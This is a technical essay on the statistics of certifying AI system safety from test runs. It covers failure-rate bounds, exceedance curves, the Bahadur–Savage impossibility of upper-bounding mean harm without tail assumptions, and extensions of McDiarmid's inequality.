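Engineers met this problem when computers took over control of aircraft, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) models a program as a sequence of inputs, each with the same small probability of triggering a failure. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take 1,141,550 years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

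Butler and Finelli found an exception. The required testing time depends on how often the system receives inputs in use and how quickly testers can replay them. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second per test, would need only 16 days of testing. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs per second. Language models are closer to the exception, because many copies can run at once and a test can take less time than the conversation it imitates. Butler and Finelli add that testers must check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. This may well be true of AI systems that give long answers or carry out multi-step tasks.

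They also examined a popular way around the limit, having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two of three versions fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if joint failures actually occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely contain none, and the calculation that assumes independence would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An evaluator who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of its safety filter also assumes independence. Directly counting the model failures that the filter misses avoids this assumption, but it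 requires the full number of samples again.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also have none. More generally, the chance of no failure in a further u hours is t/(t + u). Concluding that the median time to failure is a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing without a failure.

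After a million clean runs, the AI evaluator can give even odds that the next million will also be clean. The chance of getting through a billion conversations after release without a failure is about one in a thousand. The reasoning behind 3/n gives a similar result. To show with 95% confidence that a billion conversations will contain at most one failure on average, the evaluator needs three billion clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini say that Bayesian and classical answers usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong. In their example, an observer who tests for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours has to believe that almost from the start.

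According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its most demanding safety level, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. This approach seems right for AI evaluations too. Runs without failures are good evidence against a failure rate of one in 100,000, but almost no evidence about a rate of one in a billion unless the evaluator has a faster way to find failures than repeating the test.

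### Reporting a curve of exceedance rates

A single failure rate mixes trivial failures with grave ones. One remedy, as in the driving table, is to report separate rates for crashes, injuries and deaths. For harm scores, the evaluator fixes several thresholds before the evaluation, counts the runs above each and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound from each count. Together these bounds form an upper curve for P(X > s).

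Each bound may be wrong 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong can be higher. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each bound gets an error probability of 0.0125, and the chance of any error is at most 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05. The counts are strongly dependent, because a run above 100 is also above 10, but this limit still holds.

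Suppose a million runs in this report's main example contain ten failures, two with harm above 3 and none with harm above 10. This is a typical outcome when the tail index is 1.5.

| Threshold s | Runs above s | 95% bound for this threshold alone | Bound when all four must hold together | True rate with tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.0000170 | 0.0000197 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0000063 | 0.0000081 | 0.0000019 |
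| 10 | 0 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000044 | 0.00000032 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000044 | 0.00000001 |

The correction is mild because the multiplier for a clean record grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, from 4.38 for four thresholds to 7.60 for a hundred.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once, including any the evaluator picks after seeing the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of runs above s differs from the true rate by at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) for every s. At a million runs, this half-width is about 0.0014, or 136 times the failure rate of the running example. The band is this wide because it has the same width at every threshold and must be wide enough for those that half the runs exceed, where the variance is 1/4.

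A better band narrows in the tail. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that the error can follow the standard deviation at each threshold, up to an extra factor that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of n, and that no band of this kind can avoid that factor. Their constants are unspecified, so their result can't give a numerical bound, but Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, supplies explicit ones. For thresholds that none of a million runs exceeds, Reeve's band gives an upper bound of about 0.000014, which is a hundredth of the plain band's bound but three times the 0.0000044 from four thresholds fixed in advance. An evaluator who knows which severities matter, for instance because a law names them, should therefore fix those thresholds in advance and use the exact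 bounds.

The last row of the table also limits the rate of every more severe outcome, since a run that scores above 1,000 also scores above 100. Adding a higher threshold, such as 1,000 or a million, would not lower the limit of 0.0000044, because n runs with none above the threshold never give a limit below 3.00/n. If runs above 100 did occur at that rate, they would add about 0.00044 to the mean harm per run if each scored 101, and about 4,400 if each scored a billion. In either case, a million runs would contain none of them about 1% of the time, and the exceedance curve would be the same.

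## Why samples alone cannot bound mean harm from above

After a million runs without a failure, an evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.000003. Mean harm is the failure rate times the mean severity of a failure, so the evaluator also needs an upper limit on mean severity, but the runs contain no failures whose severity could be measured. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that neither more runs nor better analysis can supply that limit without an assumption about the distribution.

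### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Suppose a score can be arbitrarily large in either direction, and a procedure turns n independent samples of it into a confidence interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the modern form of the theorem: for every real number y, the interval contains y with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the scores. For example, even if the true mean is 5, a valid 95% interval has at least a 95% chance of containing five trillion. Because the result holds for every y, the interval's expected length is infinite.

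*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states a version of the theorem for tests of one-sided hypotheses such as "the mean is at most 1". If a test wrongly rejects the hypothesis with probability at most δ under every distribution that satisfies it, then its power, the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false, is also at most δ. When δ is 5%, the test is no more powerful than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

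Harm scores are never negative, so only half of the theorem applies to them, but a certificate depends on that half. Let U be a valid upper confidence bound on mean harm, with confidence level 1 − δ. For every y above the true mean harm, U is at least y with probability at least 1 − δ. Since y can be arbitrarily large, U is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. Even for a system that never causes harm, a valid 95% bound is infinite in at least 95% of evaluations. Likewise, if a test has at most a 5% chance of approving any system whose mean harm is over budget, it has at most a 5% chance of approving a system that never causes harm.

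### Two systems with the same record

Comparing two systems is enough to prove the core of this claim. Suppose the first never causes harm, and the second is identical except that it fails with probability 0.0000001 per run, each time with severity S. About 90% of the time, a million runs of the second system will contain no failures, so both systems will produce the same record of a million zeros. Yet the second system's mean harm is S/10,000,000 per run, which is 1 if S is ten million and a million if S is ten trillion.

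Suppose a procedure reports a finite bound u after a million zeros. If S is larger than 10,000,000 × u, the altered system's mean harm is above u, and the procedure is wrong about that system at least 90% of the time. A 95% bound may be wrong only 5% of the time, so no finite u is valid. The procedure could instead report a finite bound at random after at most about 5.5% of the records with a million zeros, and rarer hidden failures lower that limit to 5%.

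Take any system, harmless or not, with mean harm μ, and replace its score by S with probability ε. The new mean is (1 − ε)μ + εS, and Angelopoulos and colleagues choose S so that this equals the target y. The chance that n runs include a replaced score is at most nε, so the probability of any given result changes by at most nε. A valid interval contains y with probability at least 1 − δ for the new system, and hence at least 1 − δ − nε for the old one. As ε shrinks and S grows to keep the new mean at y, nε approaches zero. Hoeffding (1956), in *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions*, gives the general criterion that n observations cannot separate two sets of distributions if the sets contain members under which the n observations have almost the same distribution.

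However many runs we do, a failure can be rare enough to go unseen and severe enough to raise the mean harm. A billion runs have about a 90% chance of missing a failure of probability one in ten billion, and at a severity of ten billion that failure adds 1 to the mean. Letting the results decide when to stop doesn't help, because the original theorem covers any stopping rule under which testing is certain to end, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for scores that can take any real value. It shows that close to any distribution there is another with any mean we choose, so a test would need an unbounded number of samples on average.

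An evaluator can't guarantee a bound that is always finite even by accepting less confidence, say 80%. If a procedure always reports a finite number, a sufficiently rare and severe failure makes that number wrong in almost every evaluation, so the procedure's guaranteed confidence is zero.

The altered system has only two possible scores, 0 and S, so all its moments are finite and its tail is light. Assuming that harm has a light tail is therefore not enough. The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* point out that the theorem still holds when every distribution in the class has a finite variance, or finite moments of every order. The assumption has to include a numerical bound. For instance, if the evaluator assumes that E[X²] is at most 4, S can be at most about 6,300 in this construction, which limits the altered system's mean harm to about 0.0006.

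The same problem arises in statistical model checking, which estimates a system's properties by simulating it many times. An appendix to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) uses an event with probability τ and value v/τ, which contributes v to the mean however small τ is. A finite number of simulations cannot rule out such an event, even when the system has finitely many states.

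### Why the central limit theorem does not help

Evaluators routinely compute 95% confidence intervals for means from the average and the standard deviation. For any one system with finite, nonzero variance, the central limit theorem implies that the actual confidence of such an interval approaches 95% as the number of runs grows. But the number of runs needed to get close to 95% depends on the system, and no number is enough for all systems.

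*Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* gives an example in which the t-test fails. A score equals p with probability 1 − p and −(1 − p) with probability p, so its mean is exactly zero. With probability (1 − p)^n, all n scores equal p. Their average is then positive and their standard deviation is zero, so the one-sided t-test rejects the true hypothesis that the mean is zero. At any sample size, a small enough p makes this false rejection almost certain.

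The altered system has the same effect on an upper bound for mean harm. In the 90% of million-run evaluations that contain no failure, the usual formula gives a bound of zero whatever S is, as it does for the failure rate. The formula becomes reasonably accurate for this system after several hundred million runs, when a few dozen failures have occurred. But a failure a thousand times rarer could still be missed in the same way.

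Exceedance rates do not have this problem because the alteration raises them by at most 0.0000001, however large S is. In *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, Medarametla and Candès (2021) likewise distinguish the mean, which is sensitive to the tail, from medians and other quantiles, which have valid intervals without any assumption about the tail. For example, an evaluator can bound the severity that at most one run in 100,000 exceeds, but not the average severity of the runs beyond it.

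### Lower bounds need no tail assumption

Harm scores are at least zero, so unobserved runs can only add to the mean. An evaluator can therefore compute a lower confidence bound without any assumption about the tail. If scores could be negative, a rare and enormous benefit could cancel out all the harm the evaluator had observed.

The simplest lower bound on mean harm, E[X], comes from Markov's inequality. The average harm across the runs is nonnegative and has expectation E[X], so it reaches E[X]/δ with probability at most δ. Setting δ = 0.05 shows, with 95% confidence, that mean harm is at least 5% of the observed average.

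Sharper bounds come from testing whether mean harm is within a budget b. If it is, X/b has an expectation of at most 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls a nonnegative variable with this property an e-variable, and mixing it with the constant 1 gives another. The evaluator can therefore choose a fraction t between 0 and 1 and compute

(1 − t + tX₁/b) × … × (1 − t + tXₙ/b).

If runs are independent and mean harm is within budget, this product also has an expectation of at most 1, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. An evaluator who sees a product of 20 or more can therefore conclude that mean harm is over budget. Repeating the test for different budgets gives a lower confidence bound on mean harm, the point below which the test rejects every budget.

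The best t depends on the scores, and choosing it after seeing them would normally invalidate such a test. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that this test stays valid, and Zhu and Duchi proved it in September 2026 without any condition on moments or tails. They showed that when mean harm is within budget, even the largest product over all t reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. They also proved that a second test is valid, which extends the Clopper–Pearson method from failure counts to arbitrary nonnegative scores.

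Suppose a million runs contain ten failures that cost $1 each, for an average of $0.00001.

| Method | 95% lower bound on mean harm per run |
|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | $0.0000005 |
| Product test with the best t | $0.0000041 |
| Generalized binomial test | $0.0000054 |

Which of Zhu and Duchi's tests is stronger depends on the scores. The product test tends to do better when the evidence is spread across several large scores, and the binomial test tends to do better when most of it comes from a few. A test's p-value is the smallest error probability at which it would reject. If six of eight scores are 0 and the other two are 5, the p-value for "the mean is at most 1" is 0.94 with the product test and 0.50 with the binomial test. Zhu and Duchi show that an evaluator may use whichever p-value is smaller.

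Their proof also helps explain the asymmetry. Divide all scores by the budget, so that the hypothesis becomes E[X] ≤ 1. For each run i, Zhu and Duchi find a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 that depends only on the other runs, such that

δ + λ₁(X₁ − 1) + … + λₙ(Xₙ − 1)

is at least 1 whenever the test rejects, and at least 0 otherwise. Each term λᵢ(Xᵢ − 1) has an expectation of at most zero under the hypothesis, so the whole expression has an expectation of at most δ. The probability of rejection is therefore at most δ too. With a single run and λ = δ, the expression is δX, and the argument reduces to Markov's inequality.

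For an upper bound, the evaluator would have to reject the hypothesis E[X] ≥ 1, and the term for a single run would become λ(1 − X). This term falls without limit as X grows, so the expression stays above zero for every X only if λ = 0. The expression then always equals δ, so it never reaches 1 and the test can never reject.

Zhu and Duchi's tests can thus show that mean harm is over a budget, which is a reason to withhold a system, but not that it is within one. Failing to reject the hypothesis that mean harm is within budget is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. Their introduction is imprecise on this point, since it mentions certifying both that mean revenue exceeds a launch threshold, which the tests can do, and that mean expenditure does not exceed a budget, which they cannot.

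The tests can also miss large violations. If the altered system's failures have severity one billion, its mean harm is 100 per run, which is 100 times a budget of 1. A million runs still contain no failure 90% of the time, and the lower bound on mean harm is then zero. If one failure occurs, the binomial test gives a lower bound of about 51.

Zhu and Duchi show that whether a violation can be detected depends in general on n times the squared Hellinger distance between the system's distribution and the nearest one with mean harm within budget. Hellinger distance measures how different two distributions are. If this product tends to zero as n grows, no valid test does better in the limit than rejecting at random. If it tends to infinity, both of their tests detect the violation with probability approaching 1. In this example, the nearest distribution within budget has the same failure a hundred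 times less often, and the product is only about 0.04 for a million runs.

### Why data cannot confirm a moment bound

An evaluator who assumes a moment bound, E[X^p] ≤ M_p, can use the scores to try to refute it. Since X^p is nonnegative, the evaluator can apply the same one-sided tests to it and reject the assumption if the lower confidence bound on E[X^p] is above M_p.

Suppose the evaluator assumes that E[X²] is at most 0.001. In a million runs, a single score above about 140 is enough to reject this assumption at the 5% level. In the running example with tail index 1.5, E[X²] is infinite, but only about 0.6% of million-run evaluations contain a score that large, so the evaluator would usually miss the error.

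No check can confirm the assumption. Adding a failure of probability 0.0000001 and severity 1,000 to a system that satisfies it raises E[X²] by about 0.1, a hundred times the assumed limit, yet 90% of million-run evaluations contain no such failure. If the original system passes a check 99% of the time, the altered one passes at least 89% of the time. With a rarer and more severe failure, the two pass rates become almost equal. Chen notes that the original paper's argument also shows that data cannot bound the variance from above.

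Sample moments can't show whether the true moments are infinite, since they are finite by definition either way, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) observes. Formal tests for infinite moments exist, but they have to extrapolate from the scores in the sample. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that a moment is finite and looks for evidence against it, using extreme-value theory to infer the shape of the tail from the largest observations. Data can provide evidence in that direction, but the inference depends on the theory already describing the tail at the sample size used.

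Lorenzo Trapani's 2016 test takes as its null hypothesis that the moment is infinite, so a rejection looks like confirmation that it is finite. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019), which applies the test to economic data, points out that the test relies on the sample containing extreme values. If a heavy tail belongs to a kind of failure that occurs once in ten million runs, a million runs will usually contain none of those extreme values, and a rejection will be evidence only about the common failures.

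### Finite harm with an unknown limit

The theorem still applies when harm is finite, as real harm must be, since no failure can destroy more than there is to lose. Every distribution in the two-system construction has a largest score, S, so knowing that some limit exists rules out none of them. The evaluator also cannot estimate the limit from the scores, because the largest possible score is another quantity that, according to Chen, data cannot bound from above.

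The data may also show no sign of a distant upper limit. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) considers a variable with a very large but finite maximum, whose observed values look like a power law with a tail index below 1. An analyst who assumes that the power law continues indefinitely will conclude that the mean is infinite, even though every moment is finite.

*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the theorem does not apply when the evaluator knows an upper limit on the harm score in advance. If no score can exceed B, mean harm is at most B times the failure rate, so n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound on mean harm of about 3B/n.

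More refined methods give the same answer for a clean record. Gaffke's method, proposed in 2005, obtains a lower bound on the mean by adding a zero, the smallest possible score, to the sample and taking randomly weighted averages. If scores have a known maximum B, an evaluator can obtain an upper bound by adding B instead. Vlassis and Thomas proved the method valid in 2026, and Ming, Ramdas and colleagues found in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) that its intervals were the shortest of those they compared in simulations. After n clean runs, its upper bound is also about 3B/n. If scores have no maximum, the method cannot give an upper bound because there is no B to add.

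Such a bound becomes less useful as the limit grows. If the evaluator is sure only that no failure could cost more than $100 trillion, a million clean runs show that mean harm is at most about $300 million per run. Lowering the bound to one dollar would take 300 trillion clean runs. If a payment system limits the loss to $500, the same million runs give a bound of $0.0015.

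## Weaker conditions than a fixed bound, and the tails they still exclude

McDiarmid's inequality applies to an average of harm scores only if harm has a known maximum, and a maximum poorly describes a system that almost always scores zero. Since 2002, mathematicians have proposed weaker conditions, mostly for learning theory, where loss functions often have no maximum either.

By the Bahadur–Savage theorem, an extension of McDiarmid's inequality can certify mean harm only if it assumes something about the tail. The extensions differ in where they make this assumption and in how many runs they require. To compare them, suppose severity is exponential and the evaluator wants the average score to be within 0.00001 of mean harm, which is itself 0.00001. The chance of a larger error in a given direction should be at most 5%. If no score could exceed 1, McDiarmid's inequality would require 15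 billion runs to meet this target.

### Changes that are almost always small

The largest change that one input can cause may be much larger than the usual change. *An extension of Mcdiarmid's inequality* (Combes, 2015) gives the example of counting triangles in a random graph. Suppose the graph has 10,000 points, and any two of them have a 10% chance of sharing an edge. Adding one edge could complete up to 9,998 triangles, but it usually completes about 100. The bound in McDiarmid's inequality depends on the square of the larger number.

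Samuel Kutin published an extension in 2002 that treats the usual change and the worst change separately. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, state it as follows. Draw n scores, draw a replacement for one of them, and see how far the statistic moves. The statistic is "weakly difference-bounded" by (b, c, η) if, for each run, the change is at most c except with probability η, and never more than b. In the simplified theorem, c = L/n and η = exp(−κn) for some constants L and κ, and the conclusion is

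P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 4 exp(−t²n / (40L²)).

This holds when t is small enough and n is large enough, where both thresholds depend on b. If the change never exceeded L/n, McDiarmid's exponent would be 80 times as large, so allowing for exceptions requires about 80 times as many runs.

The average harm score fails this condition in two ways. Replacing one run changes the average by |X − X′|/n, so there is no finite b unless harm has a maximum. Even with a maximum, changes larger than L/n are too common. Their probability is the chance that two scores differ by more than L, which is about 2r × P(S > L). The theorem requires this probability to fall exponentially as n grows. It may be tiny, but it does not depend on n, because running more tests does not make a system's severe failures rarer.

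The evaluator could satisfy this part of the condition by letting L grow with n. But with exponential severity, L would have to grow in proportion to n, and the exponent t²n/(40L²) would then tend to zero. *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (Kontorovich, 2013) cites an earlier observation that Kutin's method gives exponential concentration only if the exceptions are exponentially rare. The paper's example of a score that qualifies is almost always +1 or −1, and equals +n or −n with probability roughly exp(−n²). Such a score is natural for some mathematical objects that change with n, but not for a fixed AI system.

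Combes removes the worst case b entirely. Choose a set of typical samples, and let p be the probability that the n scores fall outside it. Suppose that replacing score i changes f by at most c_i whenever the sample is typical both before and after the change, and let c̄ be the sum of the c_i. Then for every t ≥ 0

P(f − E[f | typical] ≥ t + p·c̄) ≤ p + exp(−2t² / Σc_i²).

Outside the typical set, f can behave in any way, including being unbounded. Applying the theorem to −f gives the same bound for the lower tail.

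The proof constructs a second statistic g that equals f on typical samples and has bounded differences everywhere. For any sample x, g(x) is the minimum, over all typical samples y, of f(y) plus the constants c_i for the runs in which x and y differ. McDiarmid's inequality applies to g, and since f and g can differ only on atypical samples, switching back to f adds at most p to the probability. The term p·c̄ appears because the mean of g can exceed the conditional mean of f by that much.

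This construction requires f to differ between any two typical samples by at most the sum of the c_i over the runs in which they differ. A shorter version of Combes's paper states this condition. Limiting how much f changes when one run is replaced is not always enough, because changing one typical sample into another one run at a time may require passing through atypical samples. If "typical" means that no score exceeds some level C, the two conditions are equivalent, since every intermediate sample is also typical.

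However, f concentrates around its mean over typical samples, E[f | typical], which may be far from E[f]. Combes gives the example of n fair coins and a statistic that equals 2^n if all of them land heads and zero otherwise. Its mean is exactly 1, but with 20 coins it is zero except about once in a million trials, when it is about a million. If the typical set contains every outcome except all heads, the statistic is constant there and every c_i is zero. The theorem then correctly implies that the statistic is almost always zero, which gives no information about its mean. The same problem arises with a severe failure so rare that a million runs usually miss it.

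Earlier bounds become uninformative when b is large. Combes calls this an artefact, because p contains all the required information about f outside the typical set. That is true for the conditional mean, but mean harm also includes the harm outside the typical set, which p does not limit. Combes bounds the difference between the two means by 2p times the largest absolute value of f, but this again requires a known maximum.

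Suppose the tail index is 1.5, the evaluator has a million runs, and a sample counts as typical if no score exceeds C = 100. Then p is about 1%, and the expected average over typical samples is 0.000027, which is 10% below the mean harm of 0.00003. Here c̄ is also 100, so the term p·c̄ alone is about 1, more than 30,000 times the mean harm. Raising C lowers p but increases the c_i. For either Pareto severity, keeping p·c̄ small requires C to grow so fast with n that the margin widens as the evaluator adds runs. For exponential severity, the theorem gives a useful bound with C near 38, but only with about 23 trillion runs. The evaluator also has to know p, which depends on the tail.

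### Widths that depend on the distribution

Kontorovich keeps the mean of f at the center and changes how to measure the effect of one run. McDiarmid's inequality uses the largest possible distance between two scores. Kontorovich instead draws two independent scores, X and X′, and gives the distance |X − X′| a random sign. Call the result D. The sub-Gaussian diameter Δ is the smallest σ for which

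E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every λ.

A finite Δ means that large distances are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. If all scores lie between 0 and B, then Δ is at most B. For normal scores with variance 1, the largest distance is infinite, but Δ = √2. For the average of n scores, the theorem gives

P(average − E[X] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2Δ²)).

More generally, it covers any statistic that changes by at most a fixed multiple of |x_i − x_i′| when x_i′ replaces x_i. If Δ = B, the exponent is a quarter of McDiarmid's. Kontorovich attributes this loss to the method of proof. Another theorem allows dependent runs, but subtracts from t a term that reflects how much each run can shift the distribution of later ones.

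This condition depends only weakly on how rare failures are. If every failure had severity 1, the variance of the harm score would be about 0.00001, but Δ² would be 0.043, because it falls only like 1/(2 ln(1/r)) as the failure rate r falls. The defining inequality has to hold for every λ, and at large λ even a very rare failure dominates the expectation. The theorem would therefore require 2.6 billion runs, fewer than McDiarmid's 15 billion, but 300,000 runs without a failure are enough to exclude such a failure rate directly.

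The running example's exponential severity does not have a finite Δ, because E[exp(λD)] is infinite once λ reaches 1. Kontorovich also gives a version for somewhat heavier tails, which requires E[exp(λD)] to be at most exp((a|λ|)^p/p) for some p above 1. A large p allows tails close to exponential, but exponential tails are still excluded because the expectation must be finite for every λ.

Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, include the exponential case. They measure a random variable Z by its sub-exponential norm, the largest value of (E|Z|^p)^(1/p) / p over all p above 1. The norm is finite exactly when the moments of Z grow no faster with their order than an exponential distribution's moments do, which makes the tail light. To apply it to a general statistic, they fix all the runs except run i and take Z to be the deviation of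 f from its average over that run. Let N_i be the largest norm that any values of the other runs can produce. In slightly simplified form, their theorem states that

P(f − E[f] > t) ≤ exp(−t² / (4e²ΣN_i² + 2e·max(N_i)·t)).

For small t, the first term in the denominator dominates and the bound falls like the tail of a normal distribution, while for large t the bound falls exponentially.

The average harm score with exponential severity meets this condition, but the bound is poor. The score's norm contains the factor r^(1/p), which approaches 1 as p grows, so the norm is about 1/e, or 0.37, no matter how rare failures are. Substituting N_i = 1/(en) gives the exponent nt²/(4 + 2t). An error of r then requires about 12/r² runs, or 120 billion, which is eight times as many as McDiarmid's inequality requires for scores between 0 and 1.

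Another of Maurer and Pontil's theorems gives a tighter bound when failures are rare. It replaces 4e²ΣN_i² with twice the sum of squared norms of order 2p, each defined as (E|Z|^(2p))^(1/(2p)), and multiplies the second term by q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. When p is close to 1, the first term is close to twice the variance of the average, which is small when failures are rare. But q then becomes large, so the evaluator has to balance the two terms. With p = q = 2, the comparison requires 930 million runs. At this failure rate, the best choice is q near 10, which requires about 100/r runs, or 10 million. Both theorems assume the same light tail, so the reduction from 120 billion runs comes entirely from using a moment that reflects how rarely the system fails.

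Neither result covers the Pareto severities, because their higher moments are infinite and so is the sub-exponential norm.

### Changes that depend on the sampled values

Sometimes the effect of changing one sampled value depends on the others. Suppose harm is the damage per person, x, times the number of people affected, y, and the evaluator samples x and y independently. Changing x to x′ changes the harm by |x − x′| × y. If y has no maximum, this change can exceed any fixed multiple of |x − x′|. *Concentration Inequalities for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives* (Birrell, 2025) extends Kontorovich's method to such cases.

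The samples X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and may follow different distributions. In place of the constant c_i, the theorem uses a nonnegative function h_i with finite expectation, such that

|f(x₁, …, x_i, …, x_n) − f(x₁, …, x_i′, …, x_n)| ≤ h_i(x_i, x_i′, x_{i+1}, …, x_n)

for every sample and every replacement x_i′. The function may depend on the old value, the new value and the values after position i, but not on the earlier ones. The second condition uses the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(u) = (e^u + e^(−u))/2. There must be a K above zero, possibly infinite, and finite functions ξ_i such that

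E[cosh(λh_i(X_i, X_i′, X_{i+1}, …, X_n))] ≤ exp(ξ_i(λ)) for 0 ≤ λ < K,

where X_i′ is an independent copy of X_i. Then f has a finite mean, and for every t ≥ 0

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−sup {λt − ξ₁(λ) − … − ξₙ(λ)}),

where the supremum is over λ from 0 up to K. The same bound holds for P(f − E[f] ≤ −t), which is the direction that matters for a certificate.

In the example, suppose x always lies between 0 and 1 and y has a light tail but no maximum. If x comes first in the order, its function is |x − x′| × y, which uses only a later value. Changing y to y′ changes the harm by at most |y − y′|, because x is at most 1. Both functions meet the conditions.

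The proof has four steps:

1. **Telescoping.** As in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, let V_i be the change in the expected value of f when the ith value becomes known. The V_i add up to f − E[f].

2. **Jensen's inequality.** Given the first i values, V_i is the average of f(…, X_i, …) − f(…, X_i′, …) over the replacement X_i′ and all later values. The exponential function is convex, so exp(λV_i) is at most the average of exp(λ × difference). McDiarmid's proof needs a fixed range at this point, but Jensen's inequality does not.

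3. **Symmetrisation.** X_i and X_i′ have the same distribution, so swapping them reverses the sign of the difference without changing its distribution. The expectation of exp(λ × difference) therefore equals the expectation of cosh(λ × difference). Since cosh depends only on the size of its argument and increases with it, h_i can replace the difference. This gives E[exp(λV_i)] ≤ exp(ξ_i(λ)), whatever the earlier values were.

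4. **Chernoff's bound.** Multiplying these limits from the last value back to the first bounds the moment generating function of f − E[f] by exp(Σξ_i(λ)). Markov's inequality then gives the result for each λ, and the supremum selects the best one.

Using Jensen's inequality makes the constants worse. If every h_i is a constant c_i, then cosh(λc_i) is at most exp(λ²c_i²/2), whereas Hoeffding's lemma would give exp(λ²c_i²/8), so the final exponent is again a quarter of McDiarmid's.

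For the average harm score, h_i = |x_i − x_i′|/n. Two independent runs have different scores only if at least one of them fails, which has a probability of about 2r. With exponential severity, the distance between their scores is then also exponential with mean 1. Writing λ = ns,

E[cosh(λh_i)] ≈ 1 + 2r × s²/(1 − s²) for s < 1.

The logarithm of this is at most 2rs²/(1 − s²). For an error of t = r, the exponent in the theorem is therefore nr times the largest value of s − 2s²/(1 − s²), which is 0.118 at s = 0.225. Setting exp(−0.118 × nr) equal to 0.05 gives n = 25.3/r, or about 2.5 million runs. Reducing the error to a tenth of mean harm takes about 240 million runs.

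| Condition on the effect of one run | Runs for an error equal to mean harm, exponential severity |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit for all samples | no bound |
| Fixed limit for typical samples | 23 trillion |
| Tail like a normal distribution's | no bound |
| Light tail, using only the sub-exponential norm | 120 billion |
| Light tail, using the norm and a lower moment | 10 million |
| Finite expectation of cosh(λh_i) near λ = 0 | 2.5 million |
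| Moment generating function of the score itself, for averages only | 1.7 million |

The 2.5 million runs depend on calculating the expectation of cosh(λh_i) exactly. A more convenient method is to derive ξ_i from a norm, as Birrell does in *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*. Let ‖h‖ be the smallest number v for which E[exp(h/v)] is at most 2. Then

E[cosh(λh)] ≤ 1 + 2(λ‖h‖)² / (1 − (λ‖h‖)²) for λ‖h‖ < 1.

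In the running example, this norm of |X − X′| is almost exactly 1 however rare failures are. The factor 2r then disappears from the formula, and the required number of runs rises from 2.5 million to 240 billion. So when failures are rare, the evaluator needs both an assumption about severity and a separate limit on the failure rate, which clean runs can provide.

### What the sample cannot supply

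The evaluator can calculate h_i for any pair of scores, but ξ_i limits an expectation over everything the system could produce, so "sample-dependent" in this theorem does not mean "estimated from the sample". The average of cosh(λh_i) over pairs of observed scores is finite even if the true expectation is infinite, as with any sample moment. In a typical million runs with tail index 1.5, this average is at most about 1.00002 at s = 0.225, which looks like strong support for the condition.

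An incorrect limit can invalidate the certificate even when the tail is light. Adding a hidden failure with probability 0.0000001 and severity 100 to the exponential system doubles mean harm and, at s = 0.225, raises the expectation of cosh(λh_i) from 1.000001 to about 600. Yet the hidden failure does not appear in 78% of evaluations with 2.5 million runs. An evaluator who assumes the original limit and reports the average plus 0.00001 will be wrong whenever the average is below 0.00001, which happens in about 40% of evaluations instead of 5%.

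The theorem gives no bound for either Pareto severity. Because cosh(u) is at least e^u/2, the expectation of cosh(λ|X − X′|/n) can be finite only if |X − X′| has a finite exponential moment. A power law has no such moment at any λ above zero, so no positive K exists. This is true even when the index is 2.5 and severity has a finite variance. Eshima and colleagues compare several extensions for general statistics. Those with purely exponential bounds assume either that the effect of one run has a light tail or that the statistic cannot exceed a certain level. Those that assume only finite moments have bounds that eventually fall as a power of t.

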